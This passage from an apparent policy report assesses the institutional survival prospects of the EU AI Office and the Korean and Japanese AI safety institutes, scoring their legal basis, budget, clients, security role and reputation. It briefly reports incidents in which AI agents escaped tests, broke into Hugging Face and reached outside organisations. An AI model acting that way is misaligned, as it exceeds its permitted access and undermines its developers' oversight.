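However, AI companies do not need the Office to operate, even though they must obey it. The slaughterhouses that Britain's Food Standards Agency inspects need its approval to do business, but an AI company can release a general-purpose model without the Office's prior approval. If the Office closed, the company would lose a source of guidance but could keep selling its products.

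This will change slightly when the high-risk rules begin. Some AI systems that the Office supervises, probably mainly biometric ones such as facial recognition, will need an independent assessment before their makers can sell them. The Omnibus makes the Office responsible for arranging these assessments, though outside bodies will do the testing. Even then, only a few companies would legally need the Office, so a 3 for clientele would be generous.

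National authorities have a more practical reason to defend the Office. They can't take enforcement action against the systems that it alone supervises. If an authority suspects a violation, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. A weak Office would leave these authorities to answer complaints about products they have no power over.

Campaign groups publicly support the Office. Before the new powers began, researchers and civil society organisations urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve" (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained about Europe's "silence" after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. By November, civil society groups were asking EU leaders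 to back full enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

The Office scores 2 for this organised support. The rating is slightly generous, because the campaigners mostly asked for enforcement of the Act and would probably accept another body that enforced it well. The Office also has determined opponents. Some large companies dislike the rules it enforces, and the Trump administration has criticised the EU's digital laws in general. This opposition doesn't affect the score, because the scale measures only support.

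### Security mission: dangerous models, but no security partners

The Act covers several of the dangers that concern security agencies. Companies with the most advanced models must address the risk that someone could use these models for cyberattacks or to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They must also address the risk of losing control of a model, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The Office checks whether they comply.

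This gives the Office a legal duty related to security, but that doesn't merit a 3 because the scale measures work with or for defence, intelligence or cyber agencies. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Office can investigate an American company whose model helps hackers, but it doesn't have the British institute's close ties with intelligence agencies.

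The Office scores 1, although "in name only" describes its work too harshly. Formal joint testing with the EU's cybersecurity agency or with national cyber agencies would raise the score to 2. The Office may have a route to such testing, since Uuk reports that it briefed the AI Act's advisory forum in November on an EU action plan for cybersecurity and AI.

The AI Office's limited security role probably matters less to its survival than it would for a research institute. A government might keep the British institute mainly for its security work, but the EU needs someone to enforce the AI Act even in a year without serious attacks.

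### Reputation: from writing a code to enforcing the law

The Office first became known for the code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it have a recognised way to show they comply with the Act.

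Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Getting most of the leading developers to accept the code was a success for the Office, but it doesn't prove that they respect the Office, since a company that refused would still have to obey the Act and might attract closer scrutiny.

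The most serious criticism of the Office has been about staffing. Transformer reported that the Office had well over 100 responsibilities and struggled to hire because of low pay, slow procedures and pressure to recruit from across the member states. At the time, it had not found a head for its safety unit.

The Office has since gained a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, and a panel of 60 independent experts who also support national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. These advisers should improve the Office's technical judgement, but they work part-time and can't do all the daily work of testing models and reading companies' documents.

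The Office used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor the use of their models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

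These requests were probably binding. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and under the Omnibus a company can ignore a simple request about an AI system. However, these requests concerned models, and the Commission's power to question model providers comes from a separate part of the Act that has no such exemption.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48. A request for information does not mean a company has broken the law, and the Office does not appear to have fined any model provider by early December.

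The summer's security incidents are a harder case. The Office questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and it questioned Anthropic about a model that gained access to three outside organisations. It did so because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. One likely difficulty is that the agents escaped during the companies' own tests, whereas the Act mainly governs models and systems that companies place on the EU market.

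The Commission also wants to rely less on what companies tell it. In September it was building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A spokesman said it was high time for the companies to get their models under control. The Office will need those facilities because, without its own evidence, it can't easily challenge a company's claim that a model is safe.

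The Office narrowly earns a 2 for reputation because it started promptly and has the support of outside experts. Several more years of unfilled jobs, or a failed case against a large company, could lower the score to 1.

### Does enforcing the law make the Office safer?

Greasley and Hanretty's hazard ratios imply that British regulators had about two-thirds the risk of being terminated that expert advisory bodies had, although the difference is uncertain. If 7.4% of advisory bodies ended each year, about 68% would last five years. The matching rate for regulators would be 4.9%, and about 78% would last that long.

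The Office may not share this advantage, because it lacks the independence from politicians that let those regulators signal a government's good faith. Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, is the public face of its enforcement, and she announced its first requests herself in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

If the Commission merged the Office into a larger department for digital enforcement, AI companies would face the same law, the same possible fines and perhaps the same officials, so they would have little reason to think the EU had broken a promise. The finding about regulators is therefore evidence that the EU will keep enforcing the AI Act, but much weaker evidence that the Office will survive as a separate organisation.

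The Office's history is too short to show whether it will last, although it has already survived one change of commissioner, from Thierry Breton, who signed the founding decision, to Virkkunen.

### The next Commission and pressure from Washington

Most of the foreseeable threats to the Office fall between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. The review dates come from the European Commission's *Article 112*.

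| Date | Event | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Most high-risk rules begin | The Office gets more work and a few companies that legally need it |
| 1 January 2028 | The next long-term EU budget begins | The Office needs a new source of operating money |
| 2 August 2028 | The Commission's evaluation of the Office is due | It may recommend more powers and resources |
| 2 August 2029 | A report on the Act's enforcement is due | It must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency |
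| Late 2029 | A new Commission is expected | New commissioners may rearrange departments |

The 2028 evaluation is more of an opportunity than a threat for the Office, because it must cover whether the Office has enough powers and whether the EU should upgrade it and give it more resources. A critical report could still hurt the Office if it concluded that the Office had failed for reasons that more money wouldn't fix.

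A separate agency would probably give AI enforcement the strongest legal protection it has had. It would have a founding regulation like the aviation agency's, so a new Commission couldn't dissolve it. But if the agency replaced the Office, the Office would count as ended under the definition used here, even if all its staff and cases moved to the agency. If the 2029 report rejects an agency, the Commission must consider the idea again by August 2031.

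A more ordinary risk is that a new commissioner in the next Commission, like the British ministers James and colleagues studied, could want to reorganise what a predecessor built. Merging the Office with the teams that enforce the EU's law on online platforms would be easy to justify, since the Omnibus has already given them overlapping work.

Pressure from the United States is more likely to weaken the Office than to close it. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in July 2026 under a different digital law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so a large fine against one of them could lead to new tariffs on European goods. Member governments might then ask the Commission to be lenient with AI companies, and the Office could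 keep its name and staff but rarely use its legal powers.

The Office sent its first requests to AI companies a few weeks after Trump's warning, so the warning had not stopped enforcement by the end of 2026. The first proposed fine against an American AI company will be a much better test of the Office's position, because sending questions risks little.

### The score

The Office scores 8 out of 15 (53%) when the criteria are equally weighted and 9.5 out of 16.5 (58%) on the weighted total. These totals depend most on how its founding instrument is scored. If Article 64 legally requires the Commission to keep the Office, they rise to 9 (60%) and 11.5 (70%). If only the founding decision counts, they fall to 7 (47%) and 7.5 (45%).

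| Predictor | Score | Main reasons | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | 2 | The AI Act names the Office, but defines it as a function of the Commission, which can reorganise it alone | Medium |
| Budget | 1 | It relies on its host's staff and on a multi-year programme that ends in 2027, with no fixed sum of its own | Low |
| Clientele | 2 | Campaign groups want it to enforce the Act and national authorities rely on it, but few companies will legally need it | Medium |
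| Security mission | 1 | It supervises models that pose security risks, but has little known joint work with security agencies | Medium |
| Reputation | 2 | Most leading developers signed its code and it used its powers quickly, but it has struggled to hire and has not yet tested its power to fine | Medium to low |
| Equal total | 8 out of 15 | | Likely range 7 to 9 |
| Weighted total | 9.5 out of 16.5 | | Likely range 7.5 to 11.5 |

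## The Korean AI Safety Institute

In October 2024, South Korea's science ministry announced that the institute would open the next month inside ETRI, with offices in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported the plan alongside measures to help cloud computing companies. At the launch, the institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, said that it was not a regulator and would not hold back companies that wanted to sell AI abroad, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

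President Yoon Suk Yeol, the institute's political founder, declared martial law on 3 December 2024, within days of its opening. The National Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April. Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the election in June 2025. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (2026), which follows other countries' research policy, describes a clear change of direction under Lee, especially on AI, basic research and training. The institute kept its name and its work, even though having been opened by a disgraced president made it look easy to drop.

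### Founding instrument: the minister may run an institute

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching Yoon, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 concerns a safety institute, and its title in the text published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) is the Korean AI Safety Institute's name in Korean.

The science minister probably has no duty to keep the institute open. According to *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), an English summary by Vietnam's Ministry of Justice, the minister "may" establish a safety institute and the government "may" fund it. The summary lists the institute's tasks, including analysing risks, studying ways to evaluate AI and working with other countries, but does not name a host body.

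Other accounts make Article 12 sound more binding. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* reports that the law "called for" the minister to establish or operate an institute. *Significance, Contents, and Limitations of the Korean Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, 2025) describes the institute as operated by the state under Article 12. The Vietnamese summary is probably the better guide here because it separates duties from options. In it, the minister "shall" write a national AI plan every three years but only "may" establish the institute.

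The institute scores 2 because a statute names it but lets the minister decide its future. The minister could also transfer its name and tasks from ETRI to another organisation without the Assembly's approval.

Under Lewis's model, the institute would count as an agency without a statute, because the ministry opened it about a month before the Assembly voted. That would understate its support, since lawmakers were already combining the AI bills when it opened. The final Act merged 19 of them. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a law firm's note on the vote, lists five bills from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides jointly. Most of the opposition bills came from the party of Lee, who won the presidency six months later and so inherited a law that his own side had largely written. This may have protected the institute more than the wording of Article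 12 did.

### New presidents usually rearrange the ministries

South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, and most start by reorganising the government. The ministry responsible for science and digital policy has changed after four of the last five transfers of power.

| New president | Year | Change to the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Myung-bak | 2008 | Abolished the information ministry and merged the science ministry with the education ministry |
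| Park Geun-hye | 2013 | Created a new ministry for science, digital technology and "future planning" |
| Moon Jae-in | 2017 | Renamed it the Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Yoon Suk Yeol | 2022 | Left it in place |
| Lee Jae-myung | 2025 | Made its minister a deputy prime minister |

New presidents have also closed bodies that their predecessors created. In 2014, after the Sewol ferry disaster, Park set up a Ministry of Public Safety and Security, and Moon folded it into the interior ministry three years later. Moon's committee on the "fourth industrial revolution", which advised on AI, closed in 2022, the year Yoon took office. These well-known cases don't give a closure rate, which would require counting every body each president left behind, including obscure ones that later presidents kept.

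The best comparison for the institute is the National AI Committee, which Yoon launched in September 2024 and chaired himself. The AI Basic Act gave both bodies a legal basis, but the new government remade the committee and left the institute alone. In September 2025 Lee replaced the committee with a National AI Strategy Committee (Asia Business Daily, *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*). At the end of that year the Assembly amended the Act to rename the committee and give it more members and a wider mandate (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*). The amendment changed the committee's name in Article 7 of the original law (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025) but kept the title of Article 12, which covers the institute.

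The committee sets national strategy, so a new president like Lee has an obvious reason to put his own people and priorities into it. The institute does technical work several levels below the president, and he would gain little by renaming it.

Its host, ETRI, probably helped too. ETRI dates from 1976 and has survived every reorganisation in the table, although the 2008 one moved it to a different ministry. An institute inside ETRI is less exposed to changes in the ministries than the British institute, whose parent department Burnham abolished on his first day.

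The timing also helped the institute. The Stimson Center judged the government's preparations for the AI Basic Act in 2025 insufficient. Several bodies and rules that the Act required were not ready, but the safety institute was already running. Closing it would have left the ministry with one more body to set up before January 2026.

The institute's survival in 2025 is encouraging, but it is only one case and was not a very hard test. In Lewis's American data, a president from another party raised an agency's hazard of termination by about two-thirds, but most agencies still survived the change. Lee's party had also helped to write the law. A harder test will come by June 2030, when Lee's term ends. By then the institute will have operated mostly under him, and a conservative successor might see it as Lee's, even though a conservative opened it.

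### Budget: a share of someone else's money

ETRI lists the institute as one of its units, alongside laboratories for computing, telecommunications and the metaverse. A separate yearly budget figure for the institute is hard to find.

Asia Business Daily reported at the launch that the institute's place within ETRI had drawbacks and that it had too few staff for its international work. It has probably grown since. About 30 people from the institute attended a workshop in January 2026, which gives a rough minimum for its size.

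Money Today (2026) reported in September that the next research budget would assign 4.1 trillion won to AI, an increase of 69.1%, while total research spending would rise by 11.1%. That implies about 2.4 trillion won for AI in 2026. With AI spending growing this fast, the government has no need to close a small institute to save money. But a larger AI budget doesn't guarantee the institute a larger share, and the Act permits the government to fund the institute without requiring it to.

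The institute scores 0 because it appears to depend on what ETRI and the ministry choose to give it. This is its least certain rating. The institute should score 1 if the ministry's budget sets aside a named sum for it each year.

### Clientele: companies help the institute but do not need it

On the day the institute opened, 24 companies, universities and research bodies formed an AI Safety Consortium around it. Kim said each member had described what it could contribute, and that they would share solutions to keep safety rules from becoming obstacles. The consortium gives the institute useful supporters, but a company that lends it expertise loses little if the consortium closes.

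The AI Basic Act could give companies a stronger reason to want the institute. Article 32 requires companies whose AI systems took more than a set amount of computing power to train to assess and reduce the systems' risks, prepare for safety incidents and report to the science ministry, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. The institute offers safety consulting, according to its *AI Safety Policy*, so a company without its own safety specialists could ask it for help.

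The Act gives companies little reason to hurry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), trivial for a company that can afford to train such a system. The ministry promised a year without fines, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), so none are likely before late January 2027. Companies answer legally to the ministry, which receives their reports, investigates violations and orders corrections.

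The institute's part in enforcement is less clear. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the institute would oversee assessments of safety and trust, but the tasks in the Vietnamese summary are mostly research and support. If the ministry accepted the institute's tests as proof that companies had met their duties, those companies would become clients with a practical need for the institute.

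*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, proposed another way to make the institute more useful. ITIF wants the Assembly to amend Article 12 so that the institute can test AI systems already in use, monitor their failures and publish the results. But the proposal is part of a case for a different kind of regulation, which would replace the Act's computing threshold and much of its paperwork, and ITIF's support is weak evidence of whether Korean companies would defend the institute.

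The institute scores 1 for sympathetic users. A public appeal from the consortium for its funding would raise the score to 2.

### Security mission: work on weapons risks, but mostly outside the security agencies

The institute lists "national security risk response" among its main tasks, and some of its work fits that description. In January 2026 it hosted a four-day workshop, convened by the US State Department, on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Korea AISI reports that 11 Americans took part. The institute's staff presented software that automatically writes test questions about such weapons, and tests of AI agents in a closed environment. The participants also visited the Agency for Defense Development, which does weapons research for the South Korean government, and discussed red-teaming with its experts.

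One workshop is not regular work for a security agency, and the AI Basic Act may keep the institute away from such agencies. The Act excludes AI made for defence or national security and leaves the details to a presidential decree. According to Yang, Assembly member Lee Geon-tae complained that this clause seemed to remove half of what the law covered. An official replied that the EU's law also left the subject out, because security agencies had a separate place to discuss it. If the government expands its work on AI and security, the new staff and money may go to those agencies rather than the institute.

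The institute scores 1, which is slightly harsh, as the same score was for the EU AI Office. It would score 2 if it regularly ran joint tests with the National Intelligence Service or the Korea Internet & Security Agency, which handles cyber incidents at private companies.

### Reputation: useful but not widely known

The institute publishes a quarterly forecast. Korea AISI's *Release of the Third AI Safety Forecast Report* (2026) describes an analysis of how closely keywords from three months of news coverage were connected to one another. "Regulation" had the closest connections. Experts then wrote three scenarios, in which AI safety work is led by government rules, by industry, or by countries that put their own security first.

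In March 2026 the institute released a Korean translation of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with contributors from many countries. The institute added examples from consortium members, according to its *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026). The 2026 edition was already out in English by then.

These publications help Korean readers, but they are not like the model tests the British institute is known for. The January workshop showed that the Korean institute does more technical work than appears in its reports. South Korea also helped found the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. The State Department chose the institute as a venue, which suggests that foreign specialists take it seriously.

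The institute scores 1 because there is little sign that people outside its field know it well. Giving more weight to its foreign partners could raise the score to 2. Obscurity may even have helped the institute in 2025, since James and colleagues found a link between media attention and closures.

### Could the institute leave ETRI?

If the institute were separate from ETRI, it could set its own pay and priorities, which might ease the staff shortage. The amendments passed at the end of 2025 added two articles on setting up AI research institutes, but these concern AI research in general, and the safety institute still has its own article. The amendments therefore do not seem to have been written to make the institute separate. It is unclear whether the government plans to enlarge it or take it out of ETRI.

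The new articles could still affect the institute. If the government built a large national AI laboratory, moving the safety researchers there would seem like a logical way to organize them. The move would end the institute if the laboratory spread the institute's staff among other teams.

The science ministry's early review of the AI Basic Act is another opportunity for change. The review involves companies, academics and civil society, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*. It could lead to a firmer Article 12, but it could also weaken companies' safety duties, which would reduce demand for the institute's help. The ministry has already said that it wants only the minimum necessary regulation.

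Lee's priorities favour growth. The government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 aims to make South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers. None of the plan's twelve strategic areas has "safety" in its title, though it could fit under regulation or international cooperation. A government with these aims has little reason to attack a small institute that presents itself as a help to industry. But it might neglect the institute, which could then last for years with too few people to test the most advanced models.

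### The score

The institute's equal total is 5 out of 15 (33%), and its weighted total is 7 out of 16.5 (42%). The weighted percentage is higher because of Article 12. The main doubts are whether budget, security mission and reputation should each score one point more, which would bring the totals to 8 (53%) and 9.5 (58%). If the Assembly changed "may" to "must" in Article 12 and all other scores stayed as they are now, the totals would be 6 (40%) and 9 (55%).

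| Predictor | Score | Main reasons | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | 2 | The AI Basic Act names a safety institute, but the minister may decide whether to run it | Medium to high |
| Budget | 0 | It is a unit of ETRI, and the Act allows government funding without promising any | Low |
| Clientele | 1 | It has a consortium of 24 members and offers advice, but companies' legal duties run to the ministry | Medium |
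| Security mission | 1 | It studies weapons risks and has hosted American officials, but regular work with security agencies is not established | Low |
| Reputation | 1 | It has foreign partners and supporters in both main parties, but is not widely known | Medium to low |
| Equal total | 5 out of 15 | | Likely range 5 to 7 |
| Weighted total | 7 out of 16.5 | | Likely range 7 to 9 |

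## The Japan AI Safety Institute

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked for a Japanese AI safety institute in December 2023. It opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), according to the economy ministry's announcement, METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024). Kenji Hiramoto, its secretary-general at the time, said in an interview that it opened about six weeks after Kishida's request, and that this was possible because officials were already writing AI guidelines for businesses (マイナビニュース, *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI*, 2026).

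Ten ministries and agencies took part at the start, along with five public research and technology bodies. The ministries of health, agriculture and transport have joined since.

Shigeru Ishiba replaced Kishida in October 2024, and Sanae Takaichi replaced Ishiba a year later. All three belong to the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). Neither successor closed the institute or changed its name, and Takaichi wants it to grow to about 200 people, the size of the British institute.

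### Founding instrument: a decision without a law

The institute began as an administrative arrangement among the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), the ministries and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister. No statute seems to have created it. The Cabinet Office's founding paper, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), described the institute's tasks as provisional.

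The IPA does have a statute. According to The IT Law Wiki, it dates from a 1970 law on information processing, and later amendments turned the IPA into an "incorporated administrative agency" in January 2004. Such agencies do public work but are legally separate from the ministries that oversee them. The IPA's purposes under the law include making information processing safe and reliable, according to a review by METI (2022). That is broad enough to cover AI testing, but the IPA could assign this work to any of its units, so the statute protects the IPA and not the institute it hosts.

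The AI Promotion Act of 2025 doesn't appear to name the institute either. Article 16 requires the state to collect information about AI, analyse cases in which its misuse violated people's rights, and advise businesses, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a report by 日本時事新聞, a small news site that follows the government's papers closely. The institute is supposed to help with the investigations, but the legal duty belongs to the government as a whole.

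The government's AI Basic Plan, which the Act requires, does mention the institute. A draft of the first plan in December 2025 would have doubled its staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. In a revised plan approved on 14 July 2026, the cabinet promised to strengthen the institute drastically, Jiji Press (2026) reported. But the cabinet rewrote the plan after about half a year, and could as easily drop the promise from the next one.

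The institute scores 0. It could score 1 if a cabinet-approved plan counted as a formal executive order, but the plan was to improve the institute, which already existed.

This may change soon. In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group proposed amending the AI Promotion Act to put safety duties on companies that provide very capable AI. A draft on 11 November listed four matters for the law to cover and left out the institute. A week later the group added a fifth, a larger role for the institute, as 日本時事新聞 reported. The outline doesn't describe that role or give a date for the government to send a bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament. An amendment could leave the institute in the same position as the Korean one, with a place in the law but its future still up to a minister.

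### Budget: a very large sum, but perhaps only once

The institute's known funding comes from supplementary budgets, which the Diet passes during the year on top of the main budget. It received ¥380 million from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. For fiscal 2025 the government set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen it, 23 times as much. Both figures come from 内閣府's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an April Cabinet Office paper on the institute's expansion. At the paper's exchange rate, ¥8.8 billion is nearly six times the American centre's $10 million a year.

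Much of the money will go to other organisations or to equipment. It funds methods of checking AI output in Japanese, computing facilities for tests, guidelines on AI agents, and a national laboratory's research on the safety of robots that work alongside people.

A one-off sum is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff. In December 2025, an LDP committee asked for the institute to receive stable yearly grants from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry, and to be allowed to pay experts more than civil servants earn. The Cabinet Office said in April that the government needed to consider the grants by the end of spring. It is unclear whether ministers have agreed to them.

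The institute had 31 staff in April 2026, including people who also worked elsewhere. Hiramoto had put the number of full-time staff at about 20. The Cabinet Office plans to raise the total to 60 in fiscal 2026 and to 100, half of Takaichi's target, by fiscal 2028.

Some of the new staff are on loan. The Cabinet Office asked ministries to send 13 people for one or two years, including five to work on guidelines for particular industries and three to work on security. If they all came, they would make up about a fifth of a staff of 60. Ministries that lend people have a reason to care about the institute, but they can also shrink it, without announcing a cut, by not replacing those who return.

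The institute scores 1 for having a named sum, though a strict scorer could say that two supplementary budgets aren't regular funding.

### Clientele: guides that companies may use or ignore

The institute has written guides on evaluating AI, red-teaming, data quality and responding to AI incidents. It has also written one for chief AI officers, a job that many Japanese companies have created without defining. Companies help through a working group whose sections include health care and robotics, according to the institute's own overview, J-AISI (2026). A separate consortium is developing benchmarks.

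JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* points out that the institute is not a regulator and doesn't approve AI systems or impose fines, so none of these companies legally needs it.

The proposed law could give developers more reason to want the institute. At a hearing on 11 November, Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary supported clear rules and government oversight for the most advanced developers. It also asked for a system in which one evaluation of a model would count in several countries. A Japanese institute whose tests other governments accepted would save companies money. Google was more cautious and asked the government to avoid imposing duties before a model's release, when an institute's tests are most useful.

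The institute currently scores 1 because the strongest public appeal for it came from the LDP committee, which is a political patron rather than a client. A similar appeal from a business federation would raise the score to 2.

### Security mission: planned work that had barely begun

The IPA has long experience of cyber security. It helps organisations deal with targeted attacks, works on software vulnerabilities and certifies the security of products, according to an IPA brochure. It took on further work related to national cyber security in May 2025. The institute can learn from its IPA colleagues, but their work doesn't count towards its rating.

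According to the Cabinet Office's paper, as of April 2026 the institute was not checking AI systems for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of people and money, and said the institute had ended up producing only guides for companies.

The government has since treated the matter as urgent. The July plan cited the risk of cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Four days earlier, Takaichi had said the government must be able to evaluate high-performance AI, and that she would review the AI Promotion Act and strengthen the institute for this purpose (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The institute is due to test whether criminals could misuse advanced models and to share information about AI incidents with the defence ministry and the national cyber security office.

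It is less clear that developers will let the institute test new models before release. The institute signed an agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, but the main terms listed by the Cabinet Office cover sharing information and developing tools, and don't mention early access. The LDP committee wants developers around the world to commission tests from the institute before release, which would be a much bigger role than writing guides.

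The institute scores 1 because Japan's government said in 2026 that the institute was not doing security work of the kind listed by the American centre. The American centre scored 2 for its list of security tasks, although there is little public evidence behind it. Regular joint tests with the defence ministry or the cyber security office would raise the Japanese institute's score to 2.

### Reputation: busy, but dependent on other laboratories

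The institute's first publication compared Japan's AI guidelines for business with NIST's guide to managing AI risks, to show companies how the two matched. The institute has since released free software for red-teaming and evaluating AI systems. It also leads a group on joint testing in the international network of institutes.

Hiramoto said that people abroad see the institute as a small team that works very hard. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and independent assessments are hard to find.

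The Cabinet Office's assessment is more useful because the government has an interest in praising its own institute, yet the office said the institute lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or test models itself. A national research institute had produced a dataset for making Japanese language models safer, and the AI institute gave it to other countries under its own name. The AI institute also published a testing tool that it had paid the electronics company NEC and others to build.

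Buying in expertise is sensible for a staff of 31 and may produce equally good results, but it makes the institute easier to replace, because politicians could go straight to the laboratories. The institute scores 1, although its place in the international network might justify a 2.

### Twelve ministries and no single owner

J-AISI's report for 2024 compares Japan's arrangements with Britain's. Britain put its institute inside one department, so the same department made both the policy and the technical decisions. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and other ministries set the policy together, and the institute carries it out.

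The Cabinet Office leads the council that decides policy, but the institute's secretariat is in the IPA, which the economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee. The institute lists 12 ministries and agencies as participants.

Having several owners can make the institute harder to close but also harder to improve. Suppose, as an invented example, that closing it requires the consent of the Cabinet Office, the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, and that each has a 50% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is 0.5³, or 12.5%, compared with 50% for a single owner. If a large new budget also needs all three to agree, its chance of approval falls to 12.5% as well.

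The protection is probably smaller than this, because all three ministries answer to the same prime minister. The weakness may be larger, since each ministry can protect its own programmes first when a budget is tight and assume that another will look after the institute.

The Cabinet Office's paper shows signs of this problem. Someone the office consulted was concerned that there was nowhere to discuss Japan's position in international talks on AI safety, and partner laboratories wanted a regular forum for frank discussion. The institute also has a part-time director, Akiko Murakami, who is still a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo.

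The LDP committee proposed making the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for the institute's work, alongside the existing overseers, and having it share the cost. The office that sets the policy would then be obliged to help pay for it. The proposal requires a change in the law, which would also give the Diet a chance to write the institute into the IPA's statute.

### How Japan reviews the agency around it

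A minister sets multi-year goals for each incorporated administrative agency. Before the period ends, the minister reviews the agency's work and whole organisation, and decides whether both should continue. An outside committee comments on the results. The minister can propose to abolish the agency, merge it or move its work elsewhere.

When the economy ministry last reviewed the IPA, in August 2022, it wanted the agency to become a central organisation linking government, industry and universities in digital policy. The IPA's current goals run until March 2028, so the next review, the first since the institute opened, is due in 2027.

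Abolishing or merging the IPA would require the Diet to pass a law, because each of these agencies has its own statute. In 2004, for example, two bodies merged to form the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, one of the institute's partners. If the IPA merged with another agency and the institute moved across intact, the institute would survive.

The IPA is an unlikely target for now, because the government keeps giving it more to do. Since 2024 it has taken on the institute and the job of investing in chip and AI companies, and has come under joint oversight by the Digital Agency, according to slides by IPA (2026). It also changed its English name to the Innovation Platform Agency.

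Growth brings a different risk for a small unit. The IPA warns in its slides that a larger agency can split into departments that don't work together, and it reorganised its management in July 2025 to prevent this. A manager looking for overlaps might reasonably merge the institute's security team with the IPA's other security staff, which wouldn't require a new law.

The institute's future therefore depends more on the goals ministers set for the period from April 2028 than on whether the IPA survives. The IPA would have to report on AI safety every year if ministers set a separate goal for it, but could absorb the institute into its other work if they included AI safety in a general goal on digital security.

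### Three prime ministers from one party

British ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created. Ishiba and Takaichi each inherited the institute and kept it. The plans for the institute also continued after the minister responsible for AI strategy changed from Kimi Onoda to Toshiharu Furukawa between July and November 2026.

Takaichi's decision to enlarge the institute is evidence that it can survive a change of leader, because leaders of the same party can disagree. She is well to the right of Kishida and could have treated AI safety as an obstacle to growth. Enlarging the institute lets her take credit for it without closing anything.

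A change of prime minister within the LDP is still an easier test for the institute than an election that brings in another party. The LDP's policy committees stay in place when its leader changes, and people who supported the institute under one prime minister can press the next to keep it. The committee's proposal and Takaichi's order to expand the institute both date from 19 December 2025, which suggests that the party and the government had worked on them together.

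A full change of ruling party might be a harder test. After the Democratic Party of Japan won the 2009 election, it held public hearings to find savings in government programmes. One panel recommended freezing funding for a supercomputer at RIKEN, a national research institute that is now a partner of the AI institute. Leading scientists protested, and the government restored most of the funding. The AI institute has no supporters as influential who would clearly speak up for it.

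Such changes are rare, however. The LDP has been out of power only twice since 1955, for about four years in total. The institute could therefore be quite safe for a long time because no one tries to close it.

### The score

The institute scores 4 out of 15 (27%) on the equal total and 3.5 out of 16.5 (21%) on the weighted total. These scores are low, even though the government wants to make the institute several times larger, because the scale gives no points for a prime minister's support and most of the promised staff and security work were not clearly in place by the end of 2026.

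The proposed law would make the biggest difference. If it named the institute but let ministers decide whether to keep it, the totals would rise to 6 (40%) and 7.5 (45%). If it required the institute to exist, they would be 7 (47%) and 9.5 (58%).

| Predictor | Score | Main reasons | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
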